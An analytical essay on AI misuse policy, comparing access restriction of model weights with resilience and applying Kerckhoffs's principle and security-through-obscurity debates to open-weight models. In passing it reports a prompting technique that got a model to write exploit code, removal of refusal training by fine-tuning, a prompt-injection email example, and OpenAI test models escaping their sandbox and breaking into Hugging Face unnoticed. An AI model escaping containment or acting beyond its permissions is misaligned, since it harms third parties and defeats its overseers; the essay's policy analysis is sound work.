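# Can AI safeguards rely on resilience instead of restricting access to models?

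## The two strategies and the models they concern

Access restriction and resilience are two strategies for limiting the harm that people can do with artificial intelligence (AI) models. Developers or governments can restrict who obtains a model or uses its dangerous abilities, for example by keeping the model on private servers or vetting users. People who favour resilience assume that some attackers will get those abilities anyway, so they work on systems that can withstand an attack, limit its damage and recover. Many policies combine the two strategies, but the strategies conflict, in particular over whether a developer should publish a powerful model for anyone to download. A developer who publishes one permanently gives up most means of restricting access to it.

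### Open and closed weights

A language model consists mostly of a very large file of numbers, called its weights. Training sets these numbers, which determine how the model responds to any input. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) compares them to dials that change the model's outputs when adjusted. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's knowledge. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples.

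An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Moonshot AI's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen and the DeepSeek models. The weights of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, stay private, and users send requests to the developer's service. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Few developers do this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the account of its training data that the formal definition of open source requires. The distinction between open-weight and open-source models matters little for misuse, since an attacker needs only the weights.

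*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a spectrum of access that runs from systems a company keeps for internal use, through hosted access, to unrestricted release of weights, data and code. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later, but nobody can undo an open release. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models, so companies that sell closed models are not the only ones making this point.

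Open-weight models are now close to the best closed ones. On the index that Mozilla used, the four highest-scoring models on 1 September 2026 were closed and the next four were open. The research group Epoch AI estimated that open models lag by about four months on average. Because the largest open models still need a lot of hardware and skill to run and fine-tune, Tse and colleagues expect misuse of these models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. But they add that one capable team can strip out a model's safeguards and publish the result, which people with far less skill can then use.

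### Which safeguards survive a download

A safeguard is any measure, inside a model or around it, meant to stop the model from causing or assisting serious harm. Claude Fable 5, a closed model that Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, had most of the usual ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes refusal training, which makes the model decline dangerous requests, and classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the harmful ones. The company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still get nothing dangerous. It also searched past use for patterns of misuse. It kept customers' data for 30 days for this purpose, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

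Within days the company had to use its remaining controls as well. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic considered the finding minor because weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could do the same. On 12 June the US government nonetheless barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched Fable 5 off for all customers. It then trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic doubted that the recall was justified, but it worked, and service resumed on 1 July with the patch in place for everyone.

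No developer can do this with a model that people have already downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b has more than three million downloads a month, and OpenAI could not have recalled those copies if the model had shown the same fault. The table shows what happens to each safeguard, based on Casper and colleagues, Tse and colleagues, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*.

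| Safeguard | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | Remains in the weights, but the holder can train it away |
| Input and output filters | Run as separate programs, which the holder can leave out |
| Monitoring | Ends, because requests no longer pass through the developer's service |
| Vetting and account bans | Lose their effect, because running the model takes no account |
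| Later patches | Reach only the people who choose to install them |
| Recall | Impossible for existing copies; the developer can only stop offering new downloads |

Of these six, only refusal training is part of the model itself. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data also has an effect that lasts after release, because the model never learns the dangerous subject. Tse and colleagues recommend such filtering, so they slightly overstate the case when they call safety training the only mitigation that still applies after release. Optional filters published alongside an open-weight model do not stop an attacker who knows how to leave them out, but the UK AI Security Institute notes that they can prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated misusers and give honest companies something to build into their products.

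Closed models are vulnerable too. Users find jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get around the safeguards, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find one that works across a wide range of dangerous requests. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through the service, which can let customers override its refusals. Thieves may also steal the weights. But unlike with open models, as long as the weights stay private, the developer can see at least some failures and respond to them for all users at once.

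Withholding the weights is the least selective way to restrict access to a model, and developers also use more selective restrictions. Anthropic built Claude Mythos 5 on the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, and gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports the same split for the September versions, with Fable 5.1 on general sale and Mythos 5.1 reserved for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Developers of open-weight models also restrict access temporarily. Citing the risk of misuse, Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

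### Three things called resilience

The claim that resilience can replace access restriction is hard to assess without knowing what is supposed to be resilient. It may be the model, the application around the model, or an attacker's target.

A resilient model keeps its safeguards when someone tampers with the weights. For example, a developer might remove texts about biological threats from the training data, and an attacker might later fine-tune the model on harmful examples. If the filtering worked, the attacker has little existing knowledge to recover and must train the model on the subject from the beginning.

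A resilient application stays safe when the model inside it misbehaves. For example, a company might use a model to answer customers' emails, and one email might contain a hidden instruction to send back the whole customer database. If the surrounding software doesn't let the model open that database, the attack fails even when the model tries to follow the instruction. OpenAI had a failure of resilience in July 2026. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI models under internal testing broke out of their sandbox, an environment meant to have no internet connection. They then used a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. OpenAI's staff did not notice for several days.

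A resilient target withstands attackers who have the model and can use it freely. The target may be software, a bank's customers or the health of a population. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives the example of an AI system that automates convincing, personalized scam emails. Governments can pass laws against such scams and visibly enforce them, email providers can improve their spam filters, and insurers can compensate people who lose money. These measures help whether the scammer's model is open, stolen or jailbroken.

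An attacker who downloads a model will write their own application around it, without the permissions and checks that a careful company would add. So a resilient application protects the company that runs it and the company's customers, but not the attacker's victims. A resilient model would protect those victims if its safeguard can withstand a determined attacker who has the whole file and unlimited time. Resilient targets offer the most general protection, but someone has to build each one before the attack. Tse and colleagues make the resilience of targets part of the release decision. In their scheme, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm determines how much risk it can absorb, so the same model might be safe to release in one country or year and unsafe in another.

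### The exchange of July 2026

Two public documents from the summer of 2026 state the disagreement most clearly. That July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones. In response, the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). On 24 July a group of 25 companies, investors and foundations answered with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison (2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

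The signatories conceded that released weights "are beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They then gave three reasons why openness may still be safer.

One argument was transparency. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model, find its flaws and develop safeguards for it, and open-source software had shown that transparency can be more secure than obscurity. This idea goes back to Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should remain secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. They also argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. For example, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Hugging Face had recently tried to analyse the logs of the July break-in with commercial closed models. The models refused on security grounds, so the company turned to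 open models that it could run itself.

Their remaining argument was that a few closed models amount to a few single points of failure. The suspension of Fable 5 supports this, since every customer lost the model at once and for nearly three weeks. The suspension also best shows the value of recall. But the ability to withdraw a dangerous model from everyone makes everyone depend on the developer and on the government that can give it orders.

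Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on the company's website on 27 July. He agreed that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese models, because he thought legitimate American businesses were unlikely to be the ones misusing a model. But he argued that open weights may be riskier than closed ones, because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply to them and nobody can withdraw them. He rejected what he took to be two of the letter's security claims, that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, especially in biology, where he expects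 attacks to move much faster than defences.

Amodei wanted mandatory pre-release testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. He thought the tests should be used to determine whether open models are riskier. He added that testing would have to be global to be effective, which means China would have to take part. He also asked for tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

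The word "necessarily" is Amodei's. Nvidia and the other signatories wrote that transparency *can* be more secure and that defenders need comparable models, but not that release favours defenders on balance. Yet for the most dangerous models they need something close to that claim, and the letter supports it with little more than the analogy to open-source software. Amodei offers no measurements to support his doubts either. His tests could show what a model is able to do, but they would show much less about how fast a hospital or a software vendor could get its defences in place, and the second dispute depends largely on that speed.

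The reply also leaves open what should happen to an open-weight model that fails. In June Anthropic had written that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process. Applied to an open-weight developer, that power would restrict access to the particular model without banning open-weight models as a category. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the public quarrel suggested. It is about whether developers of the most capable models must show that release is safe, or critics must show that it is not.

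Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, so it gains from every additional model people use. Replit, another signatory, builds its products on other companies' models, and its president told Forlini he would welcome the price pressure from Chinese ones. James (2026) observed in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Anthropic does, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but denied that this had ever been his aim.

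Companies' positions do not always follow their commercial interests, however. Google and OpenAI also rely mainly on closed models, and both signed the letter within days. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may have been more worried about a government deciding which models companies can offer.

Mozilla reports that by September, policymakers in Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. Mandatory testing had also met resistance. Fortune (2026) quotes Sacks objecting to any regulatory agency for AI, which he called "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. He predicted long queues of models waiting for approval.

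## Kerckhoffs's principle and the case against relying on secrecy

The July letter's argument for transparency is rooted in Kerckhoffs's principle. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, proposed it in a January 1883 article on how armies should encrypt their messages. Computer scientists later applied the principle to software, and it became the standard objection to security through obscurity, which means relying mainly on a design's secrecy for protection. Kerckhoffs's own argument is narrower than that objection, and it doesn't settle whether publishing a design makes a system safer.

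### The principle in 1883, 1949 and 1975

Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, set six requirements for a cipher that an army would use for years. It should be unbreakable in practice, even if not in mathematical theory. It should not require secrecy, and the enemy should be able to capture it without causing trouble. Its users should be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like. The cipher should also work over the telegraph, be simple, and need only one person to carry and operate it. "Kerckhoffs's principle" now refers to the requirement that the cipher not depend on secrecy.

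Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean hiding the tables, codebooks and machines, not the key. An army has to give these materials to many people, and he wrote that even if every clerk is loyal, the enemy might capture a copy in any engagement that one of the holders takes part in. In effect, only commanders-in-chief could use a system that had to stay secret, although many other officers needed a cipher. Kerckhoffs also had a precedent from Napoleon's war in Spain, when a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French general Suchet and used it to help his compatriots retake Lérida and Mequinenza.

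Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, reduced the principle to the assumption that "the enemy knows the system" in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He treated a cipher as a family of possible transformations of a message, where the key determines which one is used. The enemy knows the whole family but not the key.

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder extended the rule to computer systems in general and called it "open design". In their version, protection should come from keys or passwords that attackers lack, and should hold even if attackers understand the mechanism perfectly. They added that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret.

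### What the key does

All of these versions divide a system into a design that the enemy may know and a small secret that the enemy must not know. The division works only if the secret is hard enough to guess.

A 128-bit key is a random string of 128 ones and zeros, so there are 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. If a cipher that uses such a key has no weakness, an attacker who knows exactly how it works still has to try keys until one fits, which cryptographers call a brute-force attack. An attacker with a billion machines, each testing a billion keys per second, would need about 3.4 × 10^20 seconds, or 11 trillion years, to try every key. On average the attacker would succeed halfway through, after roughly 400 times the present age of the universe. At $1,000 a machine, the hardware alone would cost $1 trillion. Lengthening the key to 129 bits would double the attacker's work while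 adding almost none for the user.

Suppose a company uses this cipher on 10,000 devices, each with its own key, and a thief extracts the key from one of them. The company generates 128 new random bits and installs them on that device and on the server it connects to. The thief can still read any old messages recorded from that device, but the other 9,999 devices are unaffected.

If the company had relied on a secret cipher instead, a thief who learned how it worked could read the recorded messages of all 10,000 devices. Specialists would have to design and test a new cipher, and the company would then have to install it on every device. At half an hour per device, installation alone would take 5,000 hours of work, and each device would remain exposed until someone updated it.

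Kerckhoffs was less optimistic about changing keys than this example suggests. Some officers had argued that a breakable cipher was good enough, because most orders stop mattering after three or four hours and an army can always change its key. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages matter for much longer, such as those from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. He added that an enemy who had worked out a key could instantly read every later message that used it. He considered changeable keys essential, but warned against counting on them during a long campaign. Replacing a key is easy only if someone notices the leak and can reach everyone who uses it.

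### Why designers should expect the enemy to know

Designs often leak, so the difficulty of replacing them matters. *Increased security through open source* (Hoepman and Jacobs, 2008) gives two examples from software. The source code (the human-readable form of a program) for some of Diebold's voting machines leaked, and researchers who studied it found serious security flaws. Parts of the source code of Microsoft's Windows NT also became public, and the first attack based on it appeared within days. Even without a leak, attackers can use standard tools to take apart the program that customers run and work out much of how it functions.

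Outsiders also find flaws that a system's makers miss. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that if security depends only on the keys, many people can review the rest of the system without creating a danger, and a sceptical customer can check the system before relying on it. Kerckhoffs did such a review himself, exposing weaknesses in the ciphers that French military schools were teaching. He defended doing so in public, arguing that France's enemies could exploit the situation all too easily.

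*Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (Anderson, 2005) describes a more recent case from banking. Banks used specialized processors to protect the PINs of cash-machine customers. The processors had been around for some 20 years, and few people outside the payment industry had noticed them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Obscurity had hidden serious weaknesses, but the banks' position also got much worse once outsiders started looking.

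Secrecy can also make a system's owners overconfident, because they hear of few successful attacks. Kerckhoffs tells of an encrypted dispatch that reached the French war ministry during the Russo-Turkish war, while the head of the cipher office was away. The minister didn't have the key, so he asked a staff officer to try to read the message without it, and the officer succeeded in a few hours. Kerckhoffs blamed such misplaced trust in ciphers partly on the lack of serious published work on codebreaking. ARCSI (2019), a French association of cipher specialists, tells a similar story about the First World War. When the French codebreaker Georges Painvin met Fritz Nebel, who had designed a German army cipher, he told Nebel that he had been reading most of the encrypted messages. Witnesses recalled that Nebel could hardly believe it.

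Kerckhoffs's principle tells designers to assume that the enemy has the plans, but it doesn't require them to publish those plans. Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged that people used to military security often preferred to keep designs secret. Those people agreed that a mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance, but thought secrecy could make an attack more expensive and more likely to be detected. For example, a burglar who doesn't know which doors have alarms may set one off while finding out. Hiding the design is therefore a reasonable extra layer of protection if the system would hold without it, though the owner gives up some outside scrutiny.

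### When hiding a defence works

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy, tried to work out when secrecy is worth its drawbacks. Computer experts said that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers had long hidden their defences with good results. Swire explained the difference with a pit covered by leaves. The first trespasser may well fall in, but anyone who survives or sees it happen will walk around the pit next time and can tell others where it is. How well the pit works therefore depends on whether the attack is the first, how much attackers learn from each attempt, and whether they share what they learn.

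Secret defenses like hidden pits work poorly for computers on all of these counts. People die in an attack on a walled city, whereas a hacker can probe a firewall thousands of times from another continent. Swire reported that US military systems were attacked more than 10,000 times a month. He also imagined a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which have a trap that permanently freezes the program. An attacker with one copy would run a serious risk of losing it, but one with many copies would try each way in turn, then post the answer online.

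The same reasoning explains why a secret key works when a secret design doesn't. Swire compared changing keys to filling in the old pits overnight and digging new ones at random, which makes yesterday's map useless. Likewise, stealing one user's key reveals nothing about anyone else's, so an attacker has to start over with each new key.

Surveillance is an exception to Swire's case for openness. A burglar who falls into a pit discovers it, but one who walks past a hidden camera may never learn it was there. Attackers learn little about the camera from repeated attacks, so hiding it keeps working. Swire therefore thought openness suited firewalls and ordinary software better than it suited tools that detect intruders.

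Swire's 2004 version of the model also asked how much disclosure helps the defenders. It might teach them how to fix a weakness, or alert people who didn't know they had one. The summary in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* gives names to the four combinations:

| | Disclosure helps defenders a lot | Disclosure helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure helps attackers little | Open source: publish | Public domain: secrecy achieves little |
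| Disclosure helps attackers a lot | Information sharing: tell trusted defenders | Military: keep it secret |

An army can identify its own people and order them to improve their defences, so it gains little by disclosing a weakness publicly. The maker of a popular program often can't reach its users without also reaching attackers, and can't order anyone to install a fix. Public disclosure is more useful for such software because it is the only way to tell most defenders about the weakness.

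Security practitioners disputed parts of Swire's model. In a mailing-list exchange, Aitel (2004), in *Re: Security & Obscurity*, objected that Swire had misunderstood what attacking a program involves. He said researchers look for flaws on their own machines, where they control the program completely and can reset it at will, so they need only one copy and traps make no difference. Swire answered that some software runs only on other people's systems, where an attacker may not have continuous access. Aitel accepted that this was true of web applications, but considered them one of very few exceptions. They are far more common now. The exchange suggests a more precise version of Swire's rule, which is that hiding a defence helps much more when attackers have to go through its owner each time they test it, as they do with a closed AI model but not with an open-weight one.

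Shostack's *Swire on Disclosure* raises a more practical problem. Defenders find it hard to estimate how much an attacker learns from each attempt, and if they guess too low, they will keep relying on a secret that no longer protects them. Swire agreed that the estimate is often difficult. His model identifies what a defender needs to know before hiding something, but the defender may have no good way to find it out.

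### Anderson's symmetry result

Many supporters of open-source software go further than Kerckhoffs. They claim that publishing source code makes a program more secure, because with enough readers someone will spot each flaw. The usual slogan, from the programmer Eric Raymond, is that to many eyes all bugs are shallow. Opponents reply that attackers can read the code and find flaws too. *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (Anderson, 2002) showed that under ideal conditions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally.

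Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, started from research on how software becomes more reliable as people test it. Testers find the obvious bugs first. After a million hours of testing they should have found most of the bugs that cause a failure more often than once in a million hours. What remains are rarer bugs, and for a large system the rate of failure is roughly

E ≈ K/t

where t is the amount of testing so far and K depends on the initial quality of the code. Twice as much testing means half as many failures. An attacker looking for a security flaw is in effect another tester, so the average time an attacker needs also grows in proportion to t.

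Suppose working without the source code makes finding a bug λ times harder. If this affects only the attacker, the attacker's success rate falls to K/(λt), and secrecy has helped. But if the maker's testers also lack the code, they do only 1/λ as much effective testing, so λ times as many failures remain. The two factors of λ cancel, and the attacker's success rate returns to K/t.

Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems. The table uses λ = 5 and assumes that after 10,000 hours of testing with the source code, an attacker who also has the source code needs 10,000 hours to break the program.

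| Defenders' 10,000 hours of testing | Attackers have the source code | Attackers don't have it |
|---|---|---|
| With the source code | 10,000 hours to find a flaw | 50,000 hours |
| Without the source code | 2,000 hours | 10,000 hours |

The figure is 10,000 hours for both a fully open program and a fully closed one. The other two figures are for cases where only one side can see the code. A company that tests thoroughly with its own code and keeps it private does best, at 50,000 hours. Anderson expected this advantage to be short-lived in commercial software, because a few dozen employees do the early testing and tens of thousands of outside users without the code soon do far more. A company that relied on such outsiders and then suffered a leak does worst, at 2,000 hours, which is the kind of failure Kerckhoffs warned about.

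The result depends on strong assumptions. There must be enough bugs for statistics to apply, the bugs must be independent of one another, and people must find them at random and fix each one immediately. In his later paper, Anderson complained that readers had taken him to mean that open systems are never better than closed ones. He had meant the theorem as a way to find out which departures from these assumptions make open or closed systems better.

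One departure occurs when a system has a very large number of rare bugs. Anderson imagined a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker needs only one of them and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, which leaves a 99.9% chance of having missed the attacker's. If publishing the code made every bug five times easier to find, the attacker would need only about 200 hours, while the defender would still miss 99.5% of the bugs. Openness helps the attacker more in a system like this, because there are too many bugs for defenders to find them all. Some evidence suggests that real software is similar. Anderson reports that Eric Rescorla studied databases of known vulnerabilities and found that discovering vulnerabilities reduces the number remaining very slowly.

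Other departures favour openness. Programmers may write more carefully when they know that strangers will read their work, which would lower K. In the early 2000s, Windows and the open-source system GNU/Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. Anderson reasoned that the extra use should have made Windows 10 to 20 times more reliable. It clearly wasn't, so Linux probably had better code or more effective testers. This is weak evidence, since the number of reported flaws also depends on how hard people look. Anderson thought researchers would need data to determine which effects matter most, and wished for studies of programs that had split into an open and a closed version.

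### What "many eyes" requires

Jaap-Henk Hoepman and Bart Jacobs, two Dutch computer scientists, thought that Kerckhoffs's principle should "absolutely" extend to source code. They distinguished a system's security, meaning the number and severity of its flaws, from its exposure, meaning the likelihood of a successful attack. Publishing the code adds no flaws, so security is unchanged at first, but exposure rises because attackers can now see the existing flaws. They argued that security improves later, as users find and repair flaws themselves. With closed software, only the maker can issue a repair, and it may never do so if it has shut down or lost interest. They cited evidence that open-source projects release repairs almost twice as fast. The rest of their case was mostly reasoning, and they described their conclusion that the benefits outweigh the initial exposure as a "conviction".

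Hoepman and Jacobs's argument depends on someone competent reading the code, which publication doesn't guarantee. They admit that many open-source projects attract a burst of interest and are then neglected, while attackers will certainly study anything worth attacking. Anderson makes the same point about the Linux software that operates smartcards. Volunteers mostly fix the failures that annoy them, and are unlikely to give such a dull component as much attention as a hostile government could.

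Someone then has to fix the flaws that readers find. Anderson's team once gave a manufacturer nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the company spent all nine months arguing about which department was to blame. An older study found that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems after customers had reported them eight times. Anderson noted that some vendors act only when publicity forces them to, which is a reason to disclose flaws even when this also helps attackers.

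Finally, the repair has to reach the people who use the system. By 2005, most attacks on networks used flaws that already had a repair. Crypto-Gram (2001), a security newsletter, described the danger from a flaw as a curve over time and argued that defenders should try to minimize the area under it. The danger falls after a repair comes out but never reaches zero, because so many computers never receive it. The newsletter didn't blame their administrators, who faced too many repairs, many of them sloppy. A repair can even increase the danger for those who fall behind, since attackers can use it to find the flaw. Rescorla argued on these grounds that finding and fixing flaws might do more harm than good if most of the remaining bugs are independent of one another.

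Data on real attacks support part of this worry. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) found that full public disclosure of a flaw made attacks begin earlier, spread faster and reach more of the potential targets, but did not change the total number of attacks. The effect was larger when researchers were reporting many flaws at once, perhaps because attackers chose times when defenders were busy. Disclosure therefore gives defenders less time, and whether they benefit depends on how quickly they can install a fix. Hoepman and Jacobs limited their case for openness to general-purpose computers, warning that different considerations may apply to software built into other devices, which owners usually can't easily update.

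## Whether a released model has anything like a cryptographic key

Kerckhoffs could accept the capture of a cipher machine because the army would still have its keys. The developer of a released model has no secret left that an attacker needs. Many people who apply Kerckhoffs's principle to AI overlook this difference. They argue that a safeguard which needs private weights depends on secrecy, that security engineers rejected such secrecy long ago, and that developers therefore lose little by publishing the weights. This is a strong argument against some of the ways companies protect closed models, but a much weaker one for releasing dangerous models.

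### The argument in five premises

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, recommended monitoring open-weight models instead of restricting them. In Security Boulevard's *Why NTIA Support of Open-Source AI is Good for Security*, Ben Cotton of the software-security company Kusari and a co-author praised the agency for avoiding "security through obscurity". They wrote that "we can't rely on hiding generative AI as a defense", because accidents and determined attackers expose hidden things. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) said that transparency "has repeatedly proven more secure than obscurity", a slightly stronger version of the line in the July letter from Nvidia and others. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026), a paper on using AI to break ciphers, argues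 that Kerckhoffs's principle now requires open AI systems for testing ciphers, and that these can be built on open-weight models such as DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi.

None of these writers sets out the whole argument, but it seems to run as follows:

1. A secure system stays secure when attackers know how it works.
2. The safeguards on an AI model are a security system.
3. Withholding a model's weights is a way of keeping its design secret.
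4. So a safeguard that works only while the weights are private is badly designed.
5. A good safeguard would survive release, and a bad one will fail sooner or later anyway, so releasing the weights costs little.

The rule that a system should survive disclosure still depends on keeping some things secret. *Security by Obscurity*, a reply to Swire from Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, points out that cryptographers never tried to avoid secrecy altogether. They are careful about which secrets they rely on, and they prefer keys to designs. Swire himself asked "how generalizable" Kerckhoffs's assumption is, in a post to the Full Disclosure mailing list. Applying the rule to a model requires identifying what the key would be.

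### Weights as a design and as a capability

Withholding a model's weights keeps some design information private. An outsider with the weights can see how the model is built and measure what happens inside it when it refuses a request. But the weights are also the working model, so a developer that publishes them gives away the thing being protected as well as its design.

A developer can also describe its training methods and filters in full without releasing the weights, and an attacker would still have to send requests to the developer's service. People can learn less about a design from weights than from source code. Cotton illustrates the value of openness with a backdoor that someone hid in xz, a widely used compression library. A programmer working on other software noticed that the altered version was slightly slow, and maintainers dealt with it before it had spread widely. Programmers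 can read source code to find out why it misbehaves, but weights are billions of unlabelled numbers. Cotton accepts that full trust also requires open training data, which few developers provide.

A model's weights resemble a key while the model is on a closed service, because they are secret and nobody could guess them. But they behave very differently from a key once someone else has them. The table compares a 128-bit key with a model of 671 billion weights, the size of one that hobbyists were already running at home by early 2025.

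| | 128-bit key | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 16 bytes | About 671 gigabytes, at one byte per weight |
| What a thief can do with it | Read messages locked with that key | Anything the model can do |
| Substitutes | None, since only that key fits | Any model with the same abilities |
| After the owner replaces it | Useless for new messages | As capable as before |

A cryptographic key is worth protecting because nothing else can be used in its place. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack doesn't need Anthropic's exact weights, because another company's model with the same skills will do. Keeping weights private therefore protects the public only until someone releases an equally capable model, and nobody can calculate when that will happen the way a cryptographer can calculate how long it would take to guess a key.

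In a closed service, a customer's login is closer to a key. The company can give each customer a different login and cancel it without affecting anyone else. It can also publish how its safeguards work without revealing any logins. A hosted model can thus satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle reasonably well, provided its filters hold against people who understand them, but a downloaded model needs no login that could serve as a key.

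Some researchers are trying to separate the dangerous part of a model from the rest, which would make the model a little more like a cipher with a removable key. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models that store different categories of dangerous knowledge in different modules. An operator can switch a module on for trusted users and off for everyone else, so one model could replace several that were each trained without one category of dangerous data. In principle, a developer could also delete the module before publishing the remaining weights. Amodei mentioned the work in Anthropic's reply to the July letter as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. But the largest model in these experiments had 5 billion weights, less than a hundredth of the number in the example above, and the researchers call the work preliminary.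 The module would also still be a capability, so a thief could use it indefinitely, and someone else could train a substitute instead of stealing it.

A safeguard that depends on private weights may still be the best one available. Princeton CITP gives the example of a ship carrying troops across an ocean. The navy can't encrypt the ship, so it has to hide the route, even though that is the kind of secret cryptographers dislike. Criticizing the navy for relying on obscurity would make sense only if it had an alternative, and the same applies to a developer whose safeguards fail once someone can edit the weights. The navy's task is easier in one respect, because the route only has to stay secret until the ship arrives. A developer would have to protect the weights until rivals had caught up or potential victims were ready.

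### A cipher machine, a lock and a film

Cory Doctorow, a writer who campaigned against copy protection, used the German Enigma machine to explain keys in a 2004 talk to Microsoft's researchers, which EFF, an American digital-rights group, published. He said that capturing a single machine gave the Allies all kinds of intelligence because the design was the secret. But Enigma also had keys, which makes it a better illustration than his account suggests. Operators regularly changed the machine's settings, and codebreakers who knew its wiring still had to work out the current ones. A captured model has no such settings, so whoever captures it can use it just as its owner did.

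A lock resembles a cipher in this respect, because a burglar can study the published design of a good lock and still lack the key to a particular door. People have argued about publishing the flaws in bad locks since about 1853 (Johnson, 2017, *Exposing the Fallacies of Security by Obscurity*). *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) discusses a more recent case. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that someone with an ordinary key to a building could derive the master key that opens every door. Blaze wrote that the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, and they had a point that a programmer could easily miss. Software makers can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, but someone has to visit each building to replace its locks.

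Copy protection is the closest comparison to a safeguard inside a released model. A film company sells an encrypted film to a customer whose player must contain the key to show it. The company wants the customer to watch the film but not copy it. As Doctorow put it in the *Microsoft Research DRM talk*, "the attacker is also the recipient" (DRM, or digital rights management, is the industry's name for copy protection). He developed the point a year later in Craphound's *drm talk for hp research* (2005). Encryption protects a credit-card number from third parties on its way to an online store, but doesn't restrict what the store does with it afterwards. Copy protection tries to impose such a restriction on someone who already has the film, the player and the key.

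Similarly, the developer of an open-weight model wants the holder to use it for programming but not for breaking into a bank, even though the holder owns the computer it runs on. Copy protection at least hides its key in the player, whereas open weights are unlocked by design. A developer could try to lock them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes hardware that would protect the weights of models in sensitive places, even from top-tier adversaries. A customer could then run the model without being able to copy or change it, but would lose most of what people want from open weights, such as the freedom to inspect and adapt the model.

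In August 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* described open weights as the only way an AI model can truly be the user's property. That is a good reason to want them, but it also means the developer's restrictions don't last. An owner can retrain the model to hack, even if its developer trained it to refuse. As with a copied film, this needs to be done only once for everyone else to benefit. But the loss from a copied film falls mainly on the company that released it, while the loss from a misused model usually falls on people other than its developer.

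### Knowing a defence and changing it

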